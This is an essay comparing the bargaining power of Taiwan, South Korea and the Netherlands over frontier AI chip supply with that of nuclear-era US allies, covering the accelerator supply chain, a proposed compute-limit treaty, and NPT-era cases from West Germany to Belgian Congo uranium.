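# The bargaining power of chipmaking allies over frontier AI, compared with nuclear-era alliances

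## What do the chipmaking allies hold, and what would they be asked to give up?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. American companies lead in building these models but depend on foreign hardware. Taiwan fabricates the processors, South Korea makes much of the memory that sits beside them, and a Dutch company builds the machines that print the circuits. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all rely on the United States for their defence.

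In the nuclear era, the United States persuaded several allies to do without nuclear weapons of their own. It might one day ask the chipmaking allies to do without frontier AI. Supplying the hardware might let them demand more in return than those earlier allies could.

### From an American design to a data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a convenient example because researchers use it as a unit of computing power and newer accelerators go through much the same supply chain.

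Nvidia designs the chip in California and owns no chip plant. Its engineers use specialised design software, most of it American, to produce files describing billions of transistors and their wiring, layer by layer. The files go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Each layer's pattern goes onto a mask, a plate that works rather like a photographic negative.

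TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print a chip's finest layers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Inside the machine, a laser turns droplets of molten tin into plasma, which emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors use this light to project the mask's pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Coarser layers need only older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which both ASML and Japanese companies sell. Between exposures, other equipment, much of it American or Japanese, adds material to the wafer and etches it away. TSMC repeats these steps for some months to produce logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

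A logic die is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so accelerators also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron is third. The stacks go to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts them next to the logic die on a shared slab of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Other companies then build the finished accelerators into servers and ship them to data centres, where a single training run may use thousands of accelerators.

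Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most AI chips came from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and they argue that inspectors policing AI development could watch so few sites. They add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. The narrowness of the existing chain also makes several of its stages chokepoints, meaning that they have few suppliers, no quick substitute and high barriers to entry.

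None of the three allies can make an accelerator alone, since TSMC needs ASML's machines, ASML needs customers and parts from abroad, and all of them work to American designs. The plants also belong to companies, so the governments in The Hague, Taipei and Seoul mainly hold the legal power to refuse an export licence.

### The nuclear precedent

The obvious model for asking states to renounce a technology is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that it is keeping this promise. In return, the treaty recognises a right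 to peaceful nuclear technology, commits the parties to exchange it as fully as possible, and obliges all of them to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament.

In this exchange, the commitments to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections are firmer than the promise to disarm. The renunciation is outright, and a state had to start negotiating its inspection agreement within 180 days and bring it into force within eighteen months of starting. The disarmament promise sets no deadline or numerical target. A party can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

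Through alliances separate from the treaty, the United States offered many non-nuclear states extended deterrence, a promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary. The treaty itself contains no commitment to defend anyone. For an ally facing the Soviet Union or North Korea, the American promise was arguably worth more than anything in the treaty.

### What forgoing frontier AI would mean

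To forgo frontier AI, a state would commit not to train models above an agreed computing limit or host anyone else's training above it. The limit must be numerical, and the MIRI draft contains several, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
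| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Holding more than 16 H100s' worth of linked chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The last rule follows from the others. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half their peak perform about 1.6 × 10^16, so they would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. An undeclared cluster of that size is therefore too slow to break the ban in any useful time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A thousand, costing around $31 million, would reach the banned level in twelve days at the same utilization.

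The ban would apply to models well below the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit, and that between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit by mid-2025. They set it low because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing each year. A state that signed could keep using existing models and apply for exemptions for things like medical technology or self-driving cars, but it could not build a competitive general model of its own. Of the three chipmaking allies, South Korea would probably be affected most, since its government has been paying domestic companies to develop large models.

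Verifying a promise to forgo frontier AI would be intrusive. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a method in which a data centre registers what its chips have done, inspectors confirm a share of the entries, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The method is weak against distributed training, which could let several modest clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each work together. Most of the technical methods they survey still needed years of development, though they think physical access can often substitute for them. In the near future, then, allies that gave up frontier AI would have to admit foreign inspectors to their national data centres.

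The MIRI draft would also require chipmaking states to accept monitoring of production, from the plants that make high-bandwidth memory and logic dies through to packaging. Production would stop wherever monitoring proved impossible. Members would need the governing council's consent to sell chipmaking equipment, even to each other, and the council could cap the world's yearly output of AI chips. These clauses might well hurt the Netherlands more than the ban on training.

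One large difference from the NPT is that the draft's limits would also bind the United States and China. A bargain modeled on the NPT would let some states continue developing frontier AI. The MIRI numbers are useful for either version, but an ally would presumably want more in return for accepting limits while others continued.

### Has anyone made such an offer?

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that any government has made or received such an offer. The closest is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November 2026 for Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human ability to intervene, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. It contains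 no limit on training and no payment for accepting one. Burnham hopes countries will sign at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which also reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

Washington and Beijing have also been talking. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the start of a formal channel in September. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing testing practices, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. The two presidents later agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the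 talks included this.

A bill in Congress comes closer in substance, since it would reportedly outlaw superintelligence permanently (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), but it is a domestic measure and offers other countries nothing. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Any estimate of what allies would accept in return for forgoing frontier AI therefore has to be reasoned from the parties' positions, with the nuclear record as a guide.

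### Three kinds of leverage

A government has leverage over another when its ability to help or hurt that government can change the other's decisions. An ally asked to give up a technology can have leverage from three sources.

An ally has capability leverage if it can build the restricted technology itself. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, and from then on Washington had a concrete reason to worry about how safe Seoul felt. An ally has supply leverage if it can withhold an input the other side needs. If Seoul held back high-bandwidth memory (HBM) today, American companies would have accelerators they could not finish. An ally has export leverage if it can sell sensitive technology to third countries. In 1975, West Germany agreed, over American objections, to supply Brazil with uranium enrichment and reprocessing technology.

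The argument that chipmaking allies have bargaining power rests mostly on their control of supply. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that control over bottlenecks in chips and equipment may give states structural power that "does not derive directly from military superiority". The word "may" is important because control over an input only helps a government that can withstand the consequences of using it.

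These allies would also be giving up one thing and bargaining with another. A nuclear-era ally with a weapons programme bargained with the programme, and lost much of its leverage once it had dismantled the work and let inspectors in. A chipmaking ally would give up training runs but bargain with its factories, which it would still control after signing unless the agreement put them under outside control, as the MIRI draft partly would. Keeping that leverage should help it hold the United States to its promises later. But Washington may doubt that any government would cut off its best export industry over training runs that its companies were unlikely to attempt. If those runs were unlikely anyway, a promise to forgo them would also be worth little to Washington.

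### Who is an ally, and since when

The three have different security ties to the United States. The Netherlands has belonged to NATO since its founding in 1949, and South Korea has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since the 1950s. Taiwan also had a defence treaty from the 1950s, but the United States ended it at the start of 1980, after recognising the government in Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act, an American law passed in 1979, provides for selling Taiwan defensive arms and maintaining the American capacity to resist coercion of the island, but it does not oblige the United States to fight. Taiwan is therefore a security partner, and only loosely an "ally".

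Taiwan's legal position is also odd because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it would struggle to sign a new AI treaty in the ordinary way. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is treated as outside the NPT, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

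South Korea and Taiwan are especially useful for comparing the two periods. Both were clients of the United States in the nuclear era, and both took steps towards a bomb but stopped under American pressure. Both now make parts that American frontier AI needs, so we can compare what each government could demand before and after it acquired a chokepoint. South Korea gives the cleaner comparison because its defence treaty has stayed in place. Taiwan gained its chip industry but lost its treaty, and both changes may have affected what it can obtain from Washington.

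## What could dependent allies bargain with in the nuclear era?

A dependent ally could gain leverage from the possibility that it would build a bomb. The usual first step was to try to buy a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Such a plant can also serve a civil power industry, so a government could order one, deny any military purpose and leave Washington unsure of its intentions.

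Many American allies considered building their own nuclear weapons. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count in which twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued them during the Cold War, even though the United States was protecting all 27. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, argues that worries about American troop levels usually prompted these efforts. Written guarantees are vague and no court can enforce them, so allies judged the American commitment by the number of soldiers stationed in their region. A large withdrawal, or a rumour of one, made having their own bomb more attractive. Troops were therefore the obvious thing for allies to request and for Washington to threaten to withdraw.

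### West Germany

West Germany hosted six American divisions in the 1960s. It most wanted a share of control over NATO's nuclear weapons. The United States proposed a Multilateral Force with crews from several member states, but Britain and France would not back it, and the Soviet Union would not accept a non-proliferation treaty (NPT) if the force went ahead. President Johnson dropped the idea around the beginning of 1965. West Germany instead got a seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, a NATO committee that discusses nuclear policy but makes no decisions, so it had lost its largest demand before the hardest bargaining over the NPT began.

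West German leaders never openly threatened to build a bomb. They privately assured the Americans that they did not intend to, but in public they stayed vague and warned that unequal treatment would feed German nationalism. Their practical threat was to stay out of the NPT, which both superpowers wanted them to sign.

The United States tried to use its troops in West Germany as leverage in a dispute over money. By 1963, keeping them there cost about $675 million a year in foreign exchange, and Washington wanted Bonn to offset this by buying American weapons. In October 1963, Secretary of State Dean Rusk privately told the West German defence minister that the troops' presence depended on the payments. A day later, he publicly promised that the six American divisions would stay as long as they were needed. Bonn repeatedly promised to pay and then fell behind. In the first year of the 1964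 agreement, it paid $267 million towards a total of $1.14 billion. The American threat was weak because withdrawing the troops would also have damaged America's position against the Soviet Union.

West Germany did better in the treaty negotiations. It had one of the world's most advanced civil nuclear industries, and it feared that IAEA inspectors, some of them possibly Soviet, would steal industrial secrets. The superpowers agreed that inspectors from Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear agency, could apply the IAEA's controls. They also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years instead of the indefinite term in earlier drafts. The United States, speaking only for itself, added that a future federal European force could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France took part.

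Washington gave up very little with some of these concessions, since no federal European force has appeared and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. The Euratom arrangement was more valuable to West Germany because it protected an existing industry.

In February 1968, Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, gave the bluntest American warning. He told an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger that if West Germany refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* treats West Germany as evidence that protection alone may not restrain an ally. In his theory, an ally in danger can never be sure that its protector will stay, so even a strong guarantee leaves it tempted to build its own weapons. The protector has to threaten to abandon the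 ally if it continues and promise to stay if it stops. This should work best on the allies that depend most on the protector's military help.

Lanoszka doubts that Rostow's warning made much difference. Bonn had already decided against a bomb of its own, the envoy left the threat out of his written summary for Kiesinger, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty. Willy Brandt signed it in November 1969, a few weeks after becoming chancellor, largely because he wanted better relations with Moscow and Eastern Europe. West Germany ratified it in 1975. This is good evidence that the conversation mattered little, but weaker evidence against coercion in general, because Bonn could recognize the danger without Rostow's warning. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr had written in 1968 that West Germany could not risk acting "not just without, but against the allies".

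### South Korea

South Korea was poorer, and its capital lay close to the North Korean border. When President Nixon announced the withdrawal of an American division in 1970, President Park Chung-hee demanded assurances and threatened to bring home the South Korean troops fighting in Vietnam. In August he set up two agencies that would oversee a weapons programme. Physicists were working on a bomb design by late 1972, and the government arranged to get reprocessing technology from France. Around the end of 1974, American officials worked out that South Korea was trying to build a bomb.

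Park said South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. This gave Washington a reason to reassure him, but also a reason to try to stop the programme while it was still small.

The Ford administration threatened to stop the Export-Import Bank, the American government's export lender, from financing South Korea's Kori 2 reactor and other planned plants. It also pressed France, Canada and Belgium to withhold sensitive equipment. South Korea was highly vulnerable to this pressure. Its dependence on imported energy had risen from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent by the early 1970s, and it planned to use nuclear power to reduce that dependence, but the United States supplied most of the enriched uranium on the world market. France agreed to withdraw from the reprocessing project.

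It is less certain how far Washington threatened the alliance itself. According to accounts based on interviews decades later, senior officials, including Henry Kissinger, threatened to withdraw the security commitment. Lanoszka found no direct documentary evidence of an unambiguous threat to end the alliance. He gives more weight to a note by the British ambassador in Seoul, whose American counterpart, Richard Sneider, told him he had orders to tell Park that the United States would cut off all economic assistance and remove its nuclear weapons from Korea. Park could believe this more easily than a threat to abandon the country, because abandonment would have unsettled the whole region.

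In return for dropping the plant and ratifying the NPT, Park got more sophisticated weapons and promises about American troops. Ford had told him in November 1974 that the troops would stay where they were, and Kissinger later stopped Pentagon plans to rearrange them.

The promise about troops barely outlasted Ford's presidency. In May 1977 President Carter ordered a complete withdrawal by 1982. South Korean ministers began hinting again at a national nuclear capability, and Carter wanted Park told that any move to produce weapons would end the security relationship. That warning had lost much of its force because Carter was already planning to withdraw the troops. His own military and leading Democrats in Congress opposed the withdrawal, and he eventually gave it up, but it is hard to say how much the South Korean hints contributed. Experiments that broke South Korea's inspection commitments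 continued into the early 1980s.

### Taiwan

Taiwan could not bargain openly with its nuclear weapons programme, because admitting to it might have provoked Beijing and would have endangered American support. It had begun work in 1967 and bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, but Taipei denied having a weapons programme. The diplomatic cables in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), collected for the National Security Archive, show that Taiwan therefore had little room to ask for anything in return.

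In September 1976 U.S. Ambassador Leonard Unger formally protested Taiwan's secret effort to obtain reprocessing technology. Within days Taipei promised in writing to stop all reprocessing activity. The State Department had already told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurance, because it meant to keep checking. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo then offered to host American nuclear scientists at Taiwan's expense, but Unger thought visits by inspection teams would be better.

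One of these teams found suspicious work at Taiwan's nuclear research institute in early 1977. Washington then demanded that Taiwan:

- bring all its nuclear facilities and materials under its bilateral agreement with the United States;
- end any fuel-cycle work that could lead to weapons material;
- hand over its existing plutonium in return for compensation.

Chiang agreed in April, but the following year the Americans found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and he had to promise again. He complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Three months after the second promise, Carter announced he would end Taiwan's defence treaty.

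The last major confrontation came in 1988. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the research institute's deputy director and a CIA recruit, disappeared from Taiwan with his family that January. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room where technicians could handle spent fuel. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Washington threatened to cut off the heavy water that the Canadian reactor needed. By March, Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant and shut down the reactor, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

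Taiwan kept American nuclear cooperation and obtained compensation for its plutonium, but it got no stronger promise of defence. It resisted American pressure for more than a decade. Lanoszka suggests that its leaders persisted because they had little left to lose. If so, Washington gave up some of its leverage over them when it ended the defence treaty.

### Japan

Japan took six years to ratify the NPT after signing it in 1970. Even the signature was probably part of a separate negotiation over whether Okinawa would be free of nuclear weapons when the United States returned it. Nixon and Kissinger hardly pressed Japan to ratify, and Nixon had been open to a nuclear-armed Japan as a counterweight to the communist powers.

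Prime Minister Takeo Miki revived the question of ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1974 but needed to win over his own party. A safeguards agreement with the IAEA helped, since it gave Japan parity with the Euratom countries and let it carry out some of its own inspections. In April 1975 his foreign minister returned from Washington with a new statement that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack. Parliament ratified the treaty in June 1976. Lanoszka finds no sign of coercion, and the new statement mostly repeated existing US commitments.

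The dispute over Tokai was a harder test of what Japan could obtain. Japan had used French technology to build a small reprocessing plant at Tokai, and in 1977 the Carter administration objected to starting it up. On paper, the United States had strong leverage. It supplied about 90 per cent of Japan's uranium and enrichment services, and a 1972 agreement gave it a legal right to intervene. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the dispute a matter of life or death. His government invoked the NPT's right to peaceful technology and complained that European Community countries faced no comparable American veto.

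A memorandum for Carter's national security adviser warned that a refusal would cause bitter resentment and make Japan question the value of staying in the NPT. In September the two governments agreed that Tokai could run for a two-year trial, while Japan postponed its programme to develop plutonium breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. Japan had won a concession on technology that the United States was forbidding Taiwan to have.

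The United States had good reasons to trust Japan more than Taiwan. Japan had ratified the NPT and was asking openly to operate a plant, whereas Taiwan had broken private promises. But Japan was also an industrial power whose trade the United States could not disrupt without hurting itself, and Carter needed its cooperation while the Soviet Union was building up forces in East Asia. Like Taiwan, Japan relied on American military protection. Gerzhoy's measure of military dependence therefore leaves out how much the protector would lose by carrying out its threat.

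### Did protection or coercion do the work?

Lanoszka and Gerzhoy agree that many protected allies still wanted nuclear weapons. Lanoszka objects more broadly to Gerzhoy's argument that allies wanted them because they feared abandonment, so threatening to abandon them should make them want the weapons more. This objection would be decisive against an unconditional threat, but the threat Gerzhoy describes is conditional and comes with a promise to stay, so an ally that believes the promise can make itself safer by complying. Ford's approach to South Korea roughly fits that pattern, except that the threats historians can document concerned money and nuclear weapons on Korean soil. Carter's does not, because he intended to withdraw whether or not South Korea complied. Miller admires Gerzhoy's article overall but says it never makes clear how many troops or what kind of consultation would be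 enough to reassure an ally.

Miller's own explanation gives sanctions a larger role. His article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. This success is easy to miss because a deterred government leaves no programme to study. South Korea and Taiwan both started their programmes before the threat of sanctions was well established, so their persistence is weak evidence about how sanctions affected states that never started one.

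Miller and Lanoszka disagree most directly about Taiwan. The Symington Amendment, which Congress passed in June 1976, cut off aid to countries that dealt in enrichment technology without accepting inspections. Miller holds that Taiwan stopped once it understood the penalties. Lanoszka notes that the Americans discovered enrichment work within a year of the law taking effect and a hot cell a decade later, and he credits American intelligence with shutting both down. He is right that sanctions did not end Taiwan's interest, but the two explanations are compatible, since intelligence found the violations and the threat of losing supplies gave Taiwan a reason to end them.

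Lanoszka also argues that Washington pressed Seoul and Taipei too quietly to deter anyone else. His own book weakens this point by describing a public speech in October 1976 in which Ford named both as places the United States had forced to cancel reprocessing. Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book in ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9*, finds the evidence for sanctions convincing from the mid-1970s onwards.

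Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was an American strategic goal in its own right, pursued against friends as well as enemies. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, adds that newer research has undermined the conventional view of the non-proliferation system as a "grand bargain". The pressure on Seoul and Taipei supports him, since it had little to do with the exchange of promises in the NPT. Nixon's attitude to Japan is harder to reconcile with his argument. Lanoszka thinks that non-proliferation was sometimes a by-product of other aims, such as keeping Korea stable while the United States improved relations with China. What an ally could get for renouncing a bomb therefore depended partly on how much the current president cared about non-proliferation.

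The evidence for coercion is strongest in South Korea and Taiwan, where the most effective threats concerned loans, fuel and equipment. In West Germany and Japan, domestic politics and negotiated concessions explain more of the final decision. Protection mattered in all four cases because it made going without a bomb tolerable and gave the ally something to lose.

### Why the leverage was weak

A country's bargaining strength depends on its fallback, meaning what it has left if talks fail. For Taiwan or South Korea, the fallback was an unfinished weapons programme and an angry protector. In late 1974 the CIA thought Taiwan was about five years from being able to make a nuclear device. If the United States had withdrawn its support before then, Taiwan would have faced China with neither a bomb nor a protector. The United States' fallback was another nuclear-armed ally, which it badly wanted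 to avoid but could survive.

Moving closer to a bomb did not necessarily improve an ally's position. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) argues that civil nuclear programmes attract monitoring and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. For example, the South Korean reactors that might have supported a weapons programme also needed American loans and fuel. France, by contrast, was strong enough economically and technologically to build and keep its own nuclear force, and Lanoszka finds no comparable weakness that Washington could exploit.

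An ally that gave up its programme lost this leverage and had little influence over Washington afterwards. Rebuilding the programme would be slow and risky, whereas the United States could quickly go back on a promise about troops, as Park discovered in 1977.

Capability leverage therefore won allies modest concessions, mostly renewed promises of protection that the United States was already providing. South Korea also got some weapons, and West Germany and Japan got easier inspections. But this leverage did not get West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons or save Taiwan's defence treaty. The two allies that won the most also depended on American protection, but Washington could not punish either of them without seriously harming itself.

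## Did any nuclear-era ally hold something Washington needed?

In the 1940s, Belgium and Britain could withhold something the American nuclear programme needed, unlike the four allies just described. Most of the uranium for the first American bombs came from a mine in the Belgian Congo, and Britain had secured a say over both the ore and the use of the bomb.

### Uranium from the Congo

The Belgian company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga owned the Shinkolobwe mine in the south of the Belgian Congo. The mine's best ore was at least 65 per cent uranium oxide. American ore was far poorer. *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (Chenoweth, 1997) quotes a wartime geologist who put one outcrop on the plateau at a little over 0.25 per cent. By the Manhattan Project's own count, which Chenoweth also gives, it bought 18.9 million pounds of oxide, of which 14.0 million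 came from Shinkolobwe, 2.7 million from the Colorado Plateau and 2.3 million from Canada. The Congo's share was 74 per cent by that count, though Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security puts it at two-thirds.

Belgium had little chance to bargain over the first of this ore, because it was already in New York. Edgar Sengier, the company's director, had shipped about 1,250 tons there in 1940 to keep it from the Germans. In September 1942 he sold that ore to an American army officer, along with first rights to 3,000 tons still in the Congo. The officer wrote the eight-sentence agreement on a legal pad. The company received a dollar for each pound of oxide.

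When the Americans wanted more uranium, they needed the Belgian government's support to reopen the mine, which had closed in 1937 and flooded. Britain led the negotiations because British shareholders owned 30 per cent of the mining company and the Belgian government was in exile in London. Foreign minister Paul-Henri Spaak sent the final terms in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944).

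Belgium agreed to deliver ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of oxide, and gave the United States and Britain first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until ten years after the delivery contract ended. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and industry, but under clause 9(b) it needed agreement from the United States and Britain to use the ore as a source of energy. It therefore accepted a limit on its own nuclear development while supplying theirs, which is probably the closest nuclear parallel to asking a chipmaking ally to give up training runs.

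In return, the American and British governments promised in clause 9(a) to let Belgium take part "on equitable terms" if they decided to use the ore for commercial energy. The clause set no date, share or sum, and the two governments would decide when it applied. Belgium agreed ten months before the first nuclear test, when nobody had yet shown what the ore could do.

### Belgium asks for its side of the bargain

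In May 1947 Spaak asked how Washington and London meant to keep their promise. Alan Kirk, the American ambassador in Brussels, relayed Spaak's message that the clause was "of paramount importance for Belgium". A month later, according to State Department records, Kirk warned that Communists were pressing Spaak to publish the arrangements and that the Belgians wanted something in return for their ore.

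The Americans could reply that commercial nuclear energy did not exist yet. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also gave them a legal excuse, because it barred officials from sharing most nuclear information with foreign governments.

The next foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, reopened the matter in September 1949. About ten days earlier he had told the American Secretary of State that he had nothing to raise for the moment. Then President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Arneson met van Zeeland at the State Department a few days later and recorded his remarks in *Memorandum of Conversation*. The minister expected questions in parliament and wondered whether Belgium might have a research reactor. If Belgium was too exposed, perhaps the reactor could go in the Congo, or Belgian scientists could join the American programme. His prime minister had just assured parliament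 that no secret treaty for delivering uranium existed, so van Zeeland and his ambassador checked that the 1944 text was an "agreement" and not a "treaty".

Formal talks opened in January 1950 and soon turned to money. The State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*, from April 1951, sets out the American and British case. The two governments were then paying $3.40 a pound for uranium, up from $1.45 in 1945 and soon to rise to $3.90, and were putting $13 million into the mine and its surroundings. They offered $8 million over four years towards a Belgian atomic programme, about 40 cents for each pound they expected to buy, but refused to pay for development or defence in the Congo. They argued that uranium had no world market, so the only fair price was one based on production costs, and that American bombs already protected Belgium.

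The Belgians replied in June, in the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, that a cost-based price made sense only for materials that were plentiful or easy to replace. Congo ore was neither, and the deposit might run out by the end of the contracts. Union Minière calculated that the Americans were paying $2.00 to $2.50 a pound more for ore from Colorado. If it was right, the same price for Congo ore would have brought in another $40 million to $50 million over the four years, five or six times what Washington and London had offered.

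Belgium wanted to collect the difference through a higher export tax. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) record the response on 11 June of Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American programme. Dean said he did not want to be seen agreeing to a tax. Congress would provide the money more readily, he explained, if he could say that Belgium had already imposed the tax and left the United States no choice.

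A month later the Atomic Energy Commission approved a settlement that gave the Congo more revenue and Belgium technical help (*Meeting No. 578*, 1951). When the United States began to share civil nuclear technology widely in the mid-1950s, American officials allowed Belgium eight kilograms of reactor fuel, apparently to show that it had a preferred position. Britain and Belgium separately agreed to cooperate on peaceful uses, according to Hansard (1955), the record of the British parliament. Belgium's research centre at Mol started its first reactor in 1956 and, in 1962, a small power reactor of American design, the first of its type in Western Europe.

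The uranium therefore helped Belgium, a small country, develop a nuclear industry early. But Belgium waited seven years for a settlement, and it mostly received help with civil nuclear technology that Washington soon offered to many other countries.

### Britain's veto and its half of the ore

Britain had a stronger position on paper. The United States and Britain combined their bomb projects in a secret agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec on 19 August 1943. According to doc.surf's *Quebec Agreement*, neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or pass information to others, without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. In exchange, the United States could veto Britain's commercial use of nuclear energy after the war.

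The two governments also bought ore together. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust, which also had a Canadian member, to secure as much of the world's uranium and thorium as it could. *Gathering Rare Ores* (Helmreich, 1986) describes this attempt at a monopoly outside the Soviet Union. The United States took all the Congo ore until March 1946, after which Britain was to have half.

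Roosevelt and Churchill went further in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for nuclear work. It provided for full military and commercial collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. Most members of Congress had never heard of either agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which stopped most of the collaboration. Britain had no way to enforce a secret promise that Roosevelt had made without Congress.

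In 1947 Britain still had some bargaining power. It was storing ore that its own programme could not yet use, while the United States wanted more for its reactors. It also had the veto, but that soon became a liability. Two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, learned of it that year and insisted that Britain give it up, when Britain needed votes in Congress for Marshall Plan aid.

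In January 1948 the governments agreed a *modus vivendi*, an informal arrangement that did not need Congress's approval. Britain gave up its veto, and the United States gave up its veto over British commercial use. The United States would take all the Congo ore in 1948 and 1949, and could draw on British stocks if it ran short. In exchange, American scientists would share information in nine areas, which included reactor safety and the detection of distant explosions but not weapon design.

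Britain gave away its main bargaining counters, a say in whether Washington fought a nuclear war and some of its ore, for a small part of what Roosevelt had promised. The loss was smaller than it might seem, because Washington could hardly have let a foreign government make that decision and Britain did not immediately need all its ore. Britain regained close nuclear cooperation only in 1958, the year after it tested a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had also made Congress more willing to share, but proof that Britain could build advanced weapons itself seems to have helped it more than the ore ever did.

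### How the United States found other ore

American officials started looking for other sources of uranium while they still depended on the Congo. From 1943 the army paid a front company to survey the world's deposits. Its staff went through about 67,000 books and reports, and its geologists, posing as prospectors for other metals, visited more than twenty countries. In a 1945 paper that the State Department later published, officials judged that only the Soviet Union and possibly Sweden could soon challenge the Anglo-American hold on ore, though they acknowledged that geologists might well find new deposits.

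American dependence on foreign uranium grew at first. The army closed its Colorado operation in 1946, and the United States obtained no uranium from its own territory in 1947, according to figures in The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*. The table combines those figures with Chenoweth's wartime figures and a 1953 projection by American officials.

| Period | From the Congo (tons) | Total American supply (tons) | Congo's share |
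|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to the end of 1946 | 6,983 | 9,469 | 74% |
| 1947 | 1,440 | 1,577 | 91% |
| 1951 | 2,792 | 3,686 | 76% |
| 1960, as projected in 1953 | 1,700 | 13,100 | 13% |

In 1948 the AEC began to guarantee prices for uranium from American mines, which set off a prospecting rush in the western states. Canadian output grew too. South African companies learned to recover uranium from their gold ore. Their first deliveries reached the United States in April 1953, when three plants were running and nine more were due within two years. Meanwhile, shipments from Shinkolobwe fell sharply after July 1952 because open-pit mining had ended and the remaining ore was poorer.

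The extra $2.00 or more a pound that Belgium complained about was partly the cost of the shift to domestic ore. Washington was willing to pay a high price for worse ore because it was mined in the United States. Belgium could reasonably cite that price as evidence of what its own uranium was worth, but the same spending was steadily making the United States less dependent on Congolese uranium.

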